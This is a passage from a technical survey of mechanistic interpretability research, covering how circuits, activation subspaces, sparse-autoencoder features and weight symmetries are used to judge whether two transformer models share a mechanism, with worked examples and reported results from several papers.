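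To check that their tests could detect specialisation, the researchers trained small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token tells the model either to copy from the prompt or to use a memorised table. In six of these models, ablating a group of attention heads impaired copying but not memory, and ablating a group of MLPs did the opposite. When the researchers ran the same procedure as before on these six models, circuits for different rules had a similarity of 0.21, compared with 0.79 for repeated runs on one rule, and the parts specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other. This makes the finding of no specialisation for copying more credible, although two cleanly separated rules are an easy case and specialisation in a real language model may be subtler.

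### Several circuits for one task

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) worry about the opposite mistake, treating several mechanisms as one. They measure faithfulness, which is 1 when a circuit matches the full model's preference for the right answer and 0 when it does no better than the fully ablated model.

They first deliberately mixed addition with entity binding, a task in which the prompt lists which object is in which box and the model has to name the contents of one box. In Llama-3.1-8B, the addition circuit had a faithfulness of −0.17 on entity binding, and the entity-binding circuit had a faithfulness of 0.12 on addition. But a single circuit extracted from a half-and-half mixture scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on entity binding, at least as good as the separate circuits. Only 28% of its edges appeared in both separate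 circuits, while 15% appeared only in the addition circuit and 55% only in the entity-binding circuit. The search had combined two mechanisms, which the faithfulness scores did not reveal.

They then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four tasks, changing the sentence structure, complexity or subject matter, and extracted a circuit for each variant in up to three models. For each of 136 pairs of variants, they checked whether each variant's circuit was as faithful on the other variant as the other's own circuit, allowing for noise. This held in both directions for 43 pairs, in only one direction for 86, and in neither for 7. One of the clearest failures was in entity binding, where Qwen2.5-7B's circuit for questions about the first object scored 0.93 on those questions but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

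Overlap scores predicted these outcomes poorly. The median similarity was 0.45 for pairs that transferred in neither direction, 0.55 for those that transferred in one direction and 0.54 for those that transferred in both.

Rai and colleagues propose grouping examples by which edges seem to matter for each one, then searching for circuits within the groups. In the seven pairs where neither circuit transferred, the grouping largely separated the two variants. For the other pairs, the resulting circuits were not consistently more distinct than circuits from random groups.

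### Lumping or splitting

*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* treats different circuits as a single mechanism, while Rai and colleagues find several mechanisms for a single task. Their results agree where their tasks overlap. Sequence completion, one of the four tasks that Rai and colleagues used, is close to the copying task, and all nine of its pairs transferred in both directions. The seven failures came from IOI and entity binding, which *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* doesn't cover. Perhaps copying has one mechanism and entity binding has several.

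One-way transfer, the most common outcome for Rai and colleagues, is harder to interpret. It also occurred in the copying experiments. In the largest Pythia model, circuits from the two rarer bands were 92% accurate on more common words, but circuits from the two more common bands were only 72% accurate on rarer words. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* attributes this to size, since the circuits for rare words are larger and contain most of what the others contain. Size can't explain Rai and colleagues' results, because they kept the same share of edges in each circuit. They suggest that one mechanism may include the other, or that two distinct mechanisms may partly overlap, but we can't determine which is right from one-way transfer.

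Transfer in both directions doesn't prove that there is only one mechanism either. The mixed circuit for addition and entity binding explained both tasks because it contained a mechanism for each, and a circuit that explains both rare and common words could, in principle, also contain two mechanisms. If transfer fails in both directions, there may still be only one mechanism, because each search could have missed edges that are important only for the other variant.

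A double dissociation would be better evidence for splitting. In a double dissociation, ablating one set of components impairs the first variant and spares the second, and ablating another set does the reverse. Before searching for circuits, the researchers used this method to confirm that their two-rule transformers had separate routes. Noise in the search can't explain such a result, although backup components could hide a real dissociation. The seven pairs that failed in both directions are the obvious place to look for one.

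The best evidence for lumping would come from interchange interventions on the intermediate steps. In the copying task, for example, an experimenter could take a previous-token head's output from a prompt of rare words, put it into a prompt of common words, and check whether the induction head responds as it would in the original prompt. Before looking for either kind of evidence, researchers should run the search several times under the same conditions to learn how much circuits differ when nothing else has changed.

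These tests would not settle every disagreement. Chen and colleagues found 11 edges common to all their IOI circuits, three of which form a path from the input through the first MLP and one attention head to the output. A circuit of only these three edges gave the right name 86.7% of the time. When Chen and colleagues excluded them from the search, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on IOI as a whole. But it still found good circuits for sentences that begin "When John and Mary" and, separately, for sentences that begin "When Mary and John", with John as the giver in both. Whether the three edges are necessary therefore depends on whether we count IOI as one task or two.

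## Subspace identity: the same directions in activation space

Comparing mechanisms by their heads and neurons works best when each head or neuron has a single function, but many have several. In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) trace this observation to the 1980s, when Paul Smolensky and others described networks that represent things as patterns across many neurons.

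Superposition is one reason why neurons respond to several features. A network can store more features than a layer has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap. Suppose a layer has two neurons and has to represent three features that rarely occur together. The network can place their directions 120 degrees apart in the plane. When only the first feature is present, with strength 1, the readings along the three directions are 1, −0.5 and −0.5, and later units that set negative values to zero recover the correct values. When the first two are present together, each with strength 1, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so each weakens the other. This causes little error on average if they rarely occur together, but with three features and two neurons, at least one neuron has to respond to more than one feature.

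*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) cites many studies suggesting that subspaces capture a language model's features more accurately than whole components do. A subspace is the set of all points reachable by combining given directions, such as a line or plane through the origin. Swapping whole neurons or heads can miss a variable that lies along such a direction. Wu and colleagues describe a small network that judges whether two pairs of objects are both matched or both mismatched. It follows an intuitive algorithm exactly, but only along directions that combine several neurons.

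Under subspace identity, two mechanisms are the same when their computations use the same directions in activation space. This criterion has at least three versions because "the same directions" can mean different things.

### Three ways for subspaces to match

The strictest version requires the two subspaces to coincide. Principal angles measure how far they are from doing so. The first is the smallest angle between any direction in one subspace and any direction in the other, the second is the smallest angle among directions perpendicular to that first pair, and so on. Projector overlap combines the angles into one number. If the columns of $Q_A$ and $Q_B$ are $r$ perpendicular unit vectors spanning each subspace, and $\theta_1, \dots, \theta_r$ are the principal angles, the overlap is

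$$\frac{1}{r}\,\lVert Q_A^\top Q_B \rVert_F^2 = \frac{1}{r}\sum_{i=1}^{r} \cos^2\theta_i .$$

The overlap is 1 when the subspaces coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two random $r$-dimensional subspaces of a $D$-dimensional space have an average overlap of $r/D$.

Comparing directions literally makes sense for one model before and after a little further training. The coordinates of separately trained models may not correspond, because one model's activation space could be a rotated copy of the other's.

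A more lenient version asks whether the subspaces match after a linear alignment. The researcher runs both models on the same inputs, records the coordinates $z_A$ and $z_B$ within each subspace, and applies canonical correlation analysis (CCA). The first canonical correlation is

$$\rho_1 = \max_{u,v}\ \mathrm{corr}(u^\top z_A,\ v^\top z_B),$$

the highest correlation between any weighted sum of one model's coordinates and any weighted sum of the other's. Each later correlation is the highest that remains among sums uncorrelated with the earlier ones. Rotating, stretching or skewing either set of coordinates changes none of them. If all the correlations are exactly 1, an invertible linear map turns one set of coordinates into the other, and this is a proper equivalence relation. If they are only high, the usual problem with cutoffs returns.

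In the third version, two subspaces match if they have the same causal role, meaning that intervening on them has the same effect. One way to establish this is to show that both carry the same variable of an algorithm. *Model Alignment Search* (2025) describes such subspaces as having a causal effect on behaviour analogous to that of the algorithm's variables.

### Distributed alignment search

Distributed alignment search (DAS), which Geiger and colleagues developed, looks for a subspace with a given causal role. It works as follows:

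1. The researcher writes down an algorithm and chooses one of its variables. For IOI, this might be whether the repeated name comes first or second in the opening clause.
2. The researcher chooses a place in the network, such as the residual stream at the last token after a certain layer, and a number of dimensions $k$.
3. The search starts from $k$ perpendicular unit vectors, the columns of a matrix $V$.
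4. The network runs on a base input and a source input, giving activations $h_b$ and $h_s$. The part of $h_b$ inside the subspace is replaced with the corresponding part of $h_s$:
$$h^* = h_b + VV^\top(h_s - h_b).$$
5. The network continues from $h^*$. Gradient descent adjusts $V$, but not the network's weights, to bring the output closer to what the algorithm gives after the same swap.
6. The researcher tests the final subspace on new pairs of inputs and reports its interchange intervention accuracy.

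For example, let $h_b = (3, 1)$ and $h_s = (1, 5)$, and let $V$ be the single direction $(1,1)/\sqrt{2}$. The swap gives $h^* = (4, 2)$. The sum of the coordinates is now 6, as in the source, while their difference is still 2, as in the base. If the network stored one variable in the sum and another in the difference, the swap would have changed only the first, whereas swapping a single neuron would have changed both.

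Papers often describe the fourth step equivalently as rotating the space, swapping the first $k$ coordinates and rotating back. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, saves computation by learning the $k$ vectors instead of the full rotation. Researchers also have to choose $k$. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) repeats the search with different values of $k$ and keeps the best, while *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* (2026) learns $k$ together with the rotation.

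Wu and colleagues used DAS to look for name position in GPT-2 small. A single direction in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from 0) had an interchange intervention accuracy of 70%. Searching each of that layer's attention heads separately gave 0%, and combining the two most important heads gave less than 20%. They conclude that the information is spread across all the heads. A score of 0% doesn't show that a head contributes nothing, because this measure counts only swaps that change the answer, and a head may shift the output toward the expected answer without changing it. Still, one direction across all twelve heads would describe this variable much better than a list of the two most important ones.

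### Three networks trained on one Markov chain

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026), a single-author preprint, measures all three versions of subspace identity on the same models.

Schiffman looks for an "algorithmic core", a small subspace that is both active, in that activations vary along it, and relevant, in that the outputs are sensitive to it. For $N$ inputs and a layer with $D$ dimensions, let $H$ be the $N \times D$ matrix of activations, with their mean subtracted. Let $J$ contain the gradients of $K$ task-relevant outputs with respect to the activations, stacked into an $NK \times D$ matrix. Each entry of $HJ^\top$ is then the product of one activation vector with one gradient, and is large when the activation lies in a direction that affects the output. A singular value decomposition ranks the patterns in this matrix by strength, and the top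 $r$ patterns define the core:

$$HJ^\top = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad \mathcal{C} = \mathrm{span}(H^\top U_r).$$

The idea comes from control theory. In a linear system, an internal state affects the input–output behaviour only if inputs can reach it and outputs depend on it. The smallest system with a given behaviour is unique up to a change of coordinates. There is no such theorem for transformers, so Schiffman tests each core by ablation. Let $P$ be the projection onto the core. The core is sufficient if the model still performs the task with $Ph$ in place of an activation $h$, and necessary if performance falls to about chance with $h - Ph$ in place of $h$. Passing both tests doesn't show that every dimension of the core matters, or that the rest of the space contains no information about the task.

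Schiffman trained three one-layer transformers from different seeds to predict the next state of a four-state Markov chain, a random process in which the next state depends only on the current one. At each step, the chain stays in its current state with probability 0.75 and otherwise moves to the next state in a cycle, so the best possible accuracy is 75%. All three models reached 74.8%. Each had a three-dimensional core within its 64-dimensional activation space.

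| Version of subspace identity | Result for the three cores | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Same literal subspace | Projector overlap of 0.02 to 0.04; principal angles of 75 to 90 degrees | Different |
| Same after linear alignment | Average canonical correlation near 0.99 | Nearly the same |
| Same causal role | 74.8% accuracy with only the core, 24% to 26% without it | Same |

The three versions therefore give different results for the same models. The literal version is the least informative, since random three-dimensional subspaces would have an average overlap of $3/64$, or about 0.05. We would expect such a low overlap if the models' coordinates were unrelated, whether or not their mechanisms were related.

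The canonical correlations that Schiffman lists for individual pairs average 0.975 to 0.985, slightly below the headline figure. They also need a baseline, because in a follow-up with twelve models, the first two correlations between random three-dimensional subspaces were 0.89 and 0.65. The third correlation distinguished the cores much more clearly from other subspaces. It was 0.95 for the cores, 0.16 for random subspaces and 0.45 for subspaces extracted the same way from untrained models. Schiffman also searched the full activation spaces for the three directions that correlated best across models. Those directions were neither sufficient nor necessary for the task, so two subspaces can align well without carrying the computation.

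Schiffman then fitted a matrix $A$ to predict each core state from the one before, $z_{t+1} \approx A z_t$. Changing coordinates changes the entries of $A$ but not its eigenvalues, which determine how the fitted system rotates, grows or shrinks. The Markov chain's eigenvalues are $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and $0.5$, apart from the eigenvalue 1 that every Markov chain has. The matrices fitted to the three cores had eigenvalues of $0.75 \pm 0.25i$ and a third between 0.48 and 0.51.

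This match is weaker evidence of a shared algorithm than it seems. The chain generates the input sequence, so any coordinates that linearly encode the chain's current state would have the same eigenvalues, even if the network did nothing further with them. The result is good evidence that all three cores encode the state, but it gives little evidence of how the networks turn that state into a prediction.

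### Cores that grow

Schiffman also trained three two-layer transformers to add numbers modulo 53, where the count returns to 0 after 52. These models showed grokking, a sudden improvement on unseen examples long after a model has memorised its training data. Their cores became necessary and sufficient at about the same time.

The cores appear to add by rotation. The network can place the number $c$ on a circle at the angle $2\pi kc/53$, so adding 1 is a rotation by a fixed angle. Each model used several of the 26 distinct frequencies $k$, but the sets differed between models. Waves of different frequencies are uncorrelated over the full cycle of numbers, so two cores with no frequency in common would have canonical correlations of zero even though both add by rotation. The linear version of subspace identity would count them as different mechanisms, which seems too strict if we want to know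 how the models add.

The same model's core can also change size during training. With weight decay, which penalises large weights, the cores grew from about 15 dimensions to about 50 as training continued to epoch 20,000. When Schiffman switched weight decay off shortly after grokking, the cores stayed compact. As the cores grew, the number of dimensions sufficient for the task remained stable, but more and more dimensions had to be removed to disable the behaviour.

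Weight decay can enlarge a core because it penalises the sum of squares, which is smaller when several frequencies contribute to the margin. If one frequency supplies a required margin of 1, the penalty is $1^2 = 1$. If two equally useful frequencies supply half each, the penalty is $2 \times (1/2)^2 = 1/2$. In Schiffman's simplified model, the solution with the smallest penalty uses every available frequency. The model also predicts that more redundancy and stronger weight decay shorten the delay before grokking, and the experiments broadly agree.

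A 15-dimensional subspace can't be the same as a 50-dimensional one, and no invertible linear map can turn one into the other. A defender of subspace identity could compare only the dimensions sufficient for the task and conclude that the original mechanism is still present, with backups added. Whether the mechanism is the same then depends on whether backups count as part of it, as with GPT-2 small's backup heads.

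### Agreement and names in six language models

The study uses GPT-2 in three sizes, Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 9B and Qwen2.5 32B. Schiffman first tested subject–verb agreement with prompts such as "The key next to the cabinets". The score, AUC, is the probability that a model prefers plural verbs more strongly after a plural subject than after a singular one. It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0.5 for chance and 0 for perfectly reversed agreement.

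A single axis in each model passed the tests. The models normally scored 0.81 to 0.93. They scored at least 0.91 with only the axis left, 0.10 to 0.24 without it, and below 0.10 when Schiffman reflected activations to the opposite side of it. For the prompt above, the reflection lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised that of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Removing the axis takes the score well below chance, probably because every prompt contains a second noun of the opposite number, and the remaining activations favour a verb that agrees with that noun.

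Positions along the axis also correlate across models, at 0.92 to 0.97 within the GPT-2 family and 0.62 to 0.94 when different families are included. Positions along any two axes that separate singular from plural would correlate to some extent, but the correlations remained positive after Schiffman controlled for whether each noun was singular or plural.

This is good evidence that the six models store grammatical number in comparable ways, but weaker evidence that they compute it in the same way. The axis comes from the last eighth of every model, and in two of them from the final layer, by which point a model may already have selected a verb. The axis does seem to apply beyond the verbs used to find it, because steering along it while the models wrote freely also produced errors with other verbs, such as "has" and "have".

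IOI needed more than one axis. A core of 7 to 21 dimensions at the last token was sufficient for the behaviour, and reflecting it reversed the answer, but removing it left the score at 0.80 or higher. Schiffman then extracted cores at both the repeated name and the last token. The smallest pairs that passed all the tests totalled 16 to 143 dimensions. With new names and sentence frames, keeping only these cores preserved the behaviour, and reflecting either one reversed the answer. Removing both left scores of 0.53 to 0.69, so some information about the names remained outside them.

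The sizes of these cores depend on the chosen cutoffs. For agreement, the first direction was far stronger than the second. For IOI, strength declined gradually with no obvious place to stop, so Schiffman added directions until the scores crossed set thresholds. Any claim that two models have the same IOI subspace therefore depends on those thresholds.

Schiffman also compared how the two sites are connected across models. For each model, Schiffman fitted a matrix to ordinary activations to predict the core state at the last token from the core state at the repeated name. Schiffman then replaced the core state at the repeated name with the one from a prompt that repeats the other name. The model's own matrix explained 77% of the resulting change at the last token on average. A matrix from another model explained 60% after the cores were linearly aligned, and almost nothing when the alignment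 was shuffled. This is stronger evidence of a shared mechanism than matching subspaces alone, because it concerns how one part of the computation affects another.

### How much freedom the alignment has

Both the linear and the causal versions search for the best match, and a sufficiently flexible search will find a good match whether or not the mechanisms are alike. A single direction in GPT-2 small's residual stream has 768 adjustable numbers. Some researchers allow more freedom by replacing the rotation in DAS with a learnable invertible function, as *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes. If such functions could be arbitrarily complicated, almost any network would match almost any algorithm.

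Wu and colleagues accept that DAS can overfit. They criticise an experiment in which Makelov and colleagues trained a direction on a single pair of facts, so that a prompt about the Eiffel Tower would produce another landmark's city. Such a direction fits a trivial algorithm that returns the answer to the source prompt, and there is no reason to expect it to work for other facts. They recommend training on many examples and testing on different ones.

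Testing on new examples guards against overfitting, and comparisons with random subspaces and untrained networks show how much agreement would occur even without a shared mechanism. Joshi and colleagues warn that without a precise target, even well-designed metrics can validate structure that is little better than a random baseline. But these controls don't determine which maps to allow. A rotation preserves lengths and angles, while a general linear map can stretch a barely active direction until it counts as much as the main signal. Someone who thinks signal strength is part of the mechanism should therefore allow only rotations.

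### Does a successful swap find a subspace that the model uses?

Makelov and colleagues raise a different problem, which more data would not solve. A swap may change the output as intended by activating a pathway the model doesn't normally use.

They illustrate this with a network that copies a number $x$ to its output through three hidden units:

$$x \;\mapsto\; (h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x) \;\mapsto\; 2h_2 + h_3 = x.$$

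The unit $h_3$ carries the signal. The unit $h_1$ varies with the input but is disconnected from the output, and $h_2$ can affect the output but is dormant, since it is always 0. With 1 as the base input and 5 as the source, swapping along the direction $(1,1,0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines $h_1$ and $h_2$, changes the hidden state from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$. The output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, which matches the source's output exactly, although $h_3$ hasn't changed. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the swap moved this difference into the dormant unit.

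Makelov and colleagues call this an interpretability illusion and argue that it can occur in the MLP layers of real transformers. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 neurons that write to a 768-dimensional residual stream, so at least three-quarters of the dimensions of its activation space have no effect on its output. They used DAS to find a name-position direction in the layer 8 MLP, which earlier work had found unimportant for IOI. They measured the percentage of the model's preference for the right name that each swap removed, where a value above 100% means the preference reversed.

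| What they swapped | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| The direction found by DAS | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Removing the disconnected part eliminates most of the effect in the MLP but little of it in the residual stream, where Makelov and colleagues accept that DAS found a direction the model uses. They also replaced the MLP layer's weights with random numbers and found a direction with an even stronger effect, so the effect doesn't depend on anything the layer learned.

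Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion" and regard these cases as facts about distributed representations. They apply the test to $h_3$ itself, which everyone agrees carries the signal. The part of $h_3$'s direction that affects the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$, and using only this part in the swap formula gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so $h_3$'s direction also fails the test.

Their calculation leaves this part at its reduced length, while Makelov and colleagues swap along the whole line it spans, which amounts to rescaling it to length 1. By our arithmetic, rescaling gives an output of 5 for both $h_3$ and the suspect direction, so both pass. Without rescaling, the outputs are 1.8 and 2.6, so both fail. Either way, the test can't separate the two directions in this network. Makelov and colleagues say the distinction is artificial here, because rotating the hidden layer makes the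 suspect direction take the place of $h_3$. They argue that a similar rotation in a transformer would have to mix the activations of different components.

The other disagreement is about the size of the effect. The swap in the MLP changed the model's answer in only about 4% of cases, compared with 70% to 75% for the residual stream, and Wu and colleagues interpret this as a failure to find anything. They add that a percentage reduction in preference can mislead. If a model gives the right name a probability of 0.505 against the wrong one, lowering this to 0.5025 halves its preference but changes no answers. Makelov and colleagues reply, in effect, that several components often contribute to one signal, so a component that consistently supplies half of the change needed to alter the answer is significant even if it never alters the answer alone.

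The two groups obtained similar measurements for these directions in GPT-2 small and disagree mainly about how to describe them. For mechanism identity, we think Makelov and colleagues have the stronger argument. Two subspaces can respond alike to swaps even when the model ordinarily computes through only one of them. To support a claim that two models already use the same mechanism, the causal version must therefore also require that the subspace carries the variable when nobody intervenes. We can check this by swapping the whole activation or by comparing the direction with what later heads read. The residual-stream direction had a cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the Name Mover Heads' choice between the names was most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. The condition matters less if the aim is only to control the model.

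### Dictionaries that change with the seed

Unlike DAS, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not require the researcher to name a variable in advance. An SAE learns a large dictionary of directions and reconstructs each activation from a few of them. If SAE dictionaries contained the features that models use, researchers could compare two models by comparing their dictionaries.

Dictionaries trained on the same model can differ substantially. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs that differed only in their random seeds. SAEs with 131,000 features, trained on one layer of Llama 3 8B, shared only 30% of their features. The same problem appeared in three language models and with several kinds of SAE. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to break up activation space rather than a list of the features a model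 truly uses.

*Aligned Training* (2026) measures agreement between two dictionaries by matching each direction in one to the most similar direction in the other and averaging the cosine similarities. It attributes part of the instability to the architecture of SAEs, which lets the encoder and decoder vary independently, and reports that a modified training method makes dictionaries more consistent. It also warns that another proposed remedy, the archetypal SAE, seemed stable only because the compared SAEs started from the same initial values. Better agreement between seeds would make dictionaries easier to compare, but a method could also produce that agreement by repeating the same arbitrary choice.

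*Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results. It estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in a separately trained SAE. Stable features carried most of the information needed to reconstruct activations and predict text, while unstable ones had little individual effect and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text. But the unstable features reflected low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across SAEs, and each SAE divided these subspaces up differently.

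For example, suppose a model uses a whole plane, and one SAE describes it with two perpendicular directions while another uses two directions at 45 degrees to those. The best match for each direction has a cosine similarity of only 0.71, but the two planes are identical. Dictionary size, which researchers choose, can cause the same kind of disagreement, because one SAE could use two directions for the plane and another could use five. This reply supports subspace identity but weakens the case for feature identity, because only the plane recurs.

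As with circuits, comparing two models requires a baseline from repeated runs on one model. If 30% of features recur when only the seed changes, finding that two models share 30% of their features is not evidence that they differ.

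## Structural identity as equivalence under weight symmetries

Two networks can do the same computation with different weights. Suppose we copy a network but shuffle the order of the neurons in each layer, moving their connections with them. The copy goes through the same steps as the original, but its weight matrices differ almost everywhere. One version of structural identity ignores such differences by counting two networks as having the same mechanism if a symmetry of the weights turns one into the other.

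A symmetry of the weights is a transformation that changes the weights but leaves the network's output the same for every input. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys the known kinds. One reorders neurons. Another rescales neurons that use the ReLU function, which sets negative values to zero. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias doubles its output, so halving its outgoing weights restores the original function. For example, $4\,\mathrm{ReLU}(3x)$ and $2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(6x)$ are equal for every $x$.

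The orbit of a weight setting is the set of all settings that a given group of symmetries can turn it into. Being in the same orbit is an equivalence relation. It is reflexive because a group includes the transformation that changes nothing, symmetric because a group includes the reverse of every transformation, and transitive because a group includes the combined effect of any two. Orbits therefore sort weight settings into classes that don't overlap, without anyone having to choose a similarity cutoff.

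Physicists call this kind of redundancy gauge freedom. For example, adding 100 volts to the electric potential everywhere changes no measurement, because only differences in potential have effects. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) describes gauge invariance as a redundancy in the mathematical description of a physical system. *Unification of Symmetries Inside Neural Networks* (2024) applies the idea to machine learning by treating the function a network computes as the physical observable. In biology, *Symmetry, gauge freedoms, and the interpretability of sequence-function relationships* (Posfai, McCandlish and Kinney, 2025) uses the term for directions in a model's parameter space that don't affect its predictions.

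The analogy needs some care, because interpretability researchers can read every weight and intervene on every activation, not just observe a network's output. A better reason to ignore a difference in coordinates is that every intervention on one network has a counterpart with the same effect on the other. If two networks differ only in that neurons 3 and 8 have swapped places, ablating neuron 3 in one has the same effect as ablating neuron 8 in the other.

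### The symmetries of an attention head

An attention head computes a query vector $q = W_Q x$ from the residual stream $x$ at the current token, and a key vector $k = W_K y$ from the stream $y$ at each token it could attend to. The score $q^\top k$ determines how much attention that token receives. Now take any invertible matrix $G$, and replace $W_Q$ with $GW_Q$ and $W_K$ with $G^{-\top}W_K$, where $G^{-\top}$ is the inverse transpose of $G$. The new query is $Gq$, the new key is $G^{-\top}k$, and the new score is

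$$(Gq)^\top (G^{-\top}k) = q^\top G^\top G^{-\top} k = q^\top k.$$

For example, let $q = (1, 3)$ and $k = (2, 1)$, which gives a score of $1 \times 2 + 3 \times 1 = 5$. If $G$ doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, the new query is $(2, 1.5)$. The inverse transpose halves the key's first coordinate and doubles its second, so the new key is $(1, 2)$. The score is still $2 \times 1 + 1.5 \times 2 = 5$.

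The head's output weights have a similar symmetry. A value matrix $W_V$ extracts the information to copy, and an output matrix $W_O$ converts it into an addition to the residual stream. Replacing $W_V$ with $S^{-1}W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O S$ leaves the product $W_O W_V$ unchanged for any invertible $S$. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) treats this product as a single quantity that doesn't depend on the choice of coordinates. The corresponding product for the attention scores is $W_Q^\top W_K$.

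These products give a practical test of whether two heads that read from and write to the same residual stream are equivalent. If some $G$ and $S$ convert one head into the other, both of their products match. If the matrices have full rank, matching products also guarantee that such a $G$ and $S$ exist. The individual coordinates of a query have no separate significance under this criterion, since $G$ can mix them arbitrarily.

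### How large the orbits are

Wang and Wang (2026), in *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures*, prove that a standard attention layer has no other symmetries than these and the reordering of its heads. For $h$ heads with query and key vectors of dimension $d_k$ and value vectors of dimension $d_v$, the group is

$$\mathcal{G}_{\max} = \big((GL(d_k))^h \times (GL(d_v))^h\big) \rtimes S_h.$$

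Here $GL(d)$ is the set of invertible $d \times d$ matrices and $S_h$ is the set of ways to reorder $h$ heads. Each head has its own pair of matrices, which moves with the head when the order changes. The proof assumes that the projection matrices have full rank and that inputs can control the heads' attention separately, which excludes some special weight settings. Wang and Wang also tested GPT-2 models with 124 million to 1.5 billion parameters. Transformations in the group preserved the outputs to machine precision, which confirms the easy half of the theorem. The other transformations they tested caused large errors, but only the proof can rule out untested symmetries.

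They report over 1.1 million redundant dimensions in a model with 110 million parameters. We can check this figure by assuming the usual dimensions for such a model, with 12 layers of 12 heads and 64-dimensional queries, keys and values. A $64 \times 64$ matrix has $64^2$ adjustable entries, and each head has two of them, so the total is

$$12 \times 12 \times (64^2 + 64^2) = 1{,}179{,}648,$$

or about 1.1% of the parameters. Reordering heads adds nothing to this count because it is a jump between separate settings, although there are about 479 million possible orders for the 12 heads of a single layer.

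For GPT-2, van Nierop counts 1,473,409 redundant dimensions. Of these, 293,761 come from rotating the residual stream. All layers must use the same rotation because they read from and write to the same stream, and the rotation must preserve the direction that layer normalisation removes when it subtracts the mean.

These rotations are symmetries only if the learned gains are absorbed into the neighbouring weight matrices. After normalising, GPT-2 multiplies each coordinate by its own gain, and a rotation mixes coordinates that have different gains. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (Sweeney, 2026) shows that if the gains are left in place, the stream's coordinates can only be permuted, apart from one sign flip applied to all of them together. The same computation therefore belongs to a larger or smaller orbit depending on how its weights are stored.

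Many newer models, including LLaMA and Qwen, have smaller orbits because they use rotary position encoding, which splits each query and key into pairs of coordinates and rotates each pair by an angle that depends on the token's position. The score becomes $q^\top R k$, where the rotation $R$ depends on the distance between the two tokens. *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026) explains that most choices of $G$ no longer cancel because $R$ is between the two matrices.

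In the earlier example, suppose $R$ turns the key by 90 degrees, from $(2, 1)$ to $(-1, 2)$. The original query's score with this turned key happens to be 5 again. The transformed key turns from $(1, 2)$ to $(-2, 1)$, and its score with the transformed query is $2 \times (-2) + 1.5 \times 1 = -2.5$. The two scores now differ, so stretching one coordinate and shrinking the other is no longer a symmetry.

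The matrices that still work are those that rotate and rescale each pair of coordinates separately. Wang and Wang (2026) report in a companion paper, *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers*, that this reduces the redundant dimensions for queries and keys from $d_k^2$ per head to $d_k$, or from 4,096 to 64 when $d_k = 64$. The 110-million-parameter model would then have 599,040 redundant dimensions in total, nearly all from values and outputs. In grouped-query attention, several query heads share one key and value head. *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that all the heads in a group must then share the same rotation, so fewer redundant dimensions remain. By our arithmetic, groups of four would leave 149,760.

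### Differences that the criterion removes

Applying a weight symmetry can change the results of common interpretability methods without changing the function the model computes. *Same Function, Different Gradients* (2026) gives an example that uses gradients, which measure how sensitive the output or loss is to each weight. Multiplying a head's query matrix by 10 and dividing its key matrix by 10 leaves the attention scores the same, but makes the query matrix's gradient ten times smaller and the key matrix's gradient ten times larger. A researcher who ranks heads by the size of these gradients could therefore get a different ranking for the same function.

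Sweeney makes a similar point about lists of important coordinates, arguing that the question "which neuron is this?" is ill-posed without a specified coordinate system. Coordinate 17 in one model might be minus coordinate 203 in another that computes the same function. The sign can differ in models such as Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, which divide the residual stream by its root mean square without first subtracting the mean. Flipping a coordinate's sign doesn't change its square, so its sign is arbitrary, like its position.

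To test whether the signs matter, Sweeney relabelled the coordinates of a small Qwen2.5 model and moved an adapter, a small set of additional weights trained to classify sentiment, into the relabelled model. The adapter's accuracy was 0.945 before the move. After the move, it was 0.944 when Sweeney carried over both positions and signs, and 0.523 with positions alone, which is no better than the model without an adapter.

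The criterion also preserves some differences between models, because no symmetry of attention changes how many heads are needed to produce an answer. He and colleagues found that GPT-2 small needs three heads for the IOI task and other models need two, so these models still differ under any change of coordinates.

### Are separately trained models rotated copies?

Separately trained models don't compute exactly the same function, so they can't lie on the same orbit, but they might still differ mainly in their coordinates. In *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, McCann (2026) claims that independently trained transformers of the same architecture compute the same function in residual streams that differ by an essentially random rotation, and that a single matrix can undo the rotation. The paper is a preprint by an independent researcher, and its largest models have about 70 million parameters.

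McCann ran two models on the same batch of inputs and recorded their centred activations at the same place, as matrices $A_0$ and $A_N$. A standard method called orthogonal Procrustes then finds the rotation (possibly with a reflection) that brings the second set as close as possible to the first:

$$R = \arg\min_{O^\top O = I} \lVert A_N O - A_0 \rVert_F.$$

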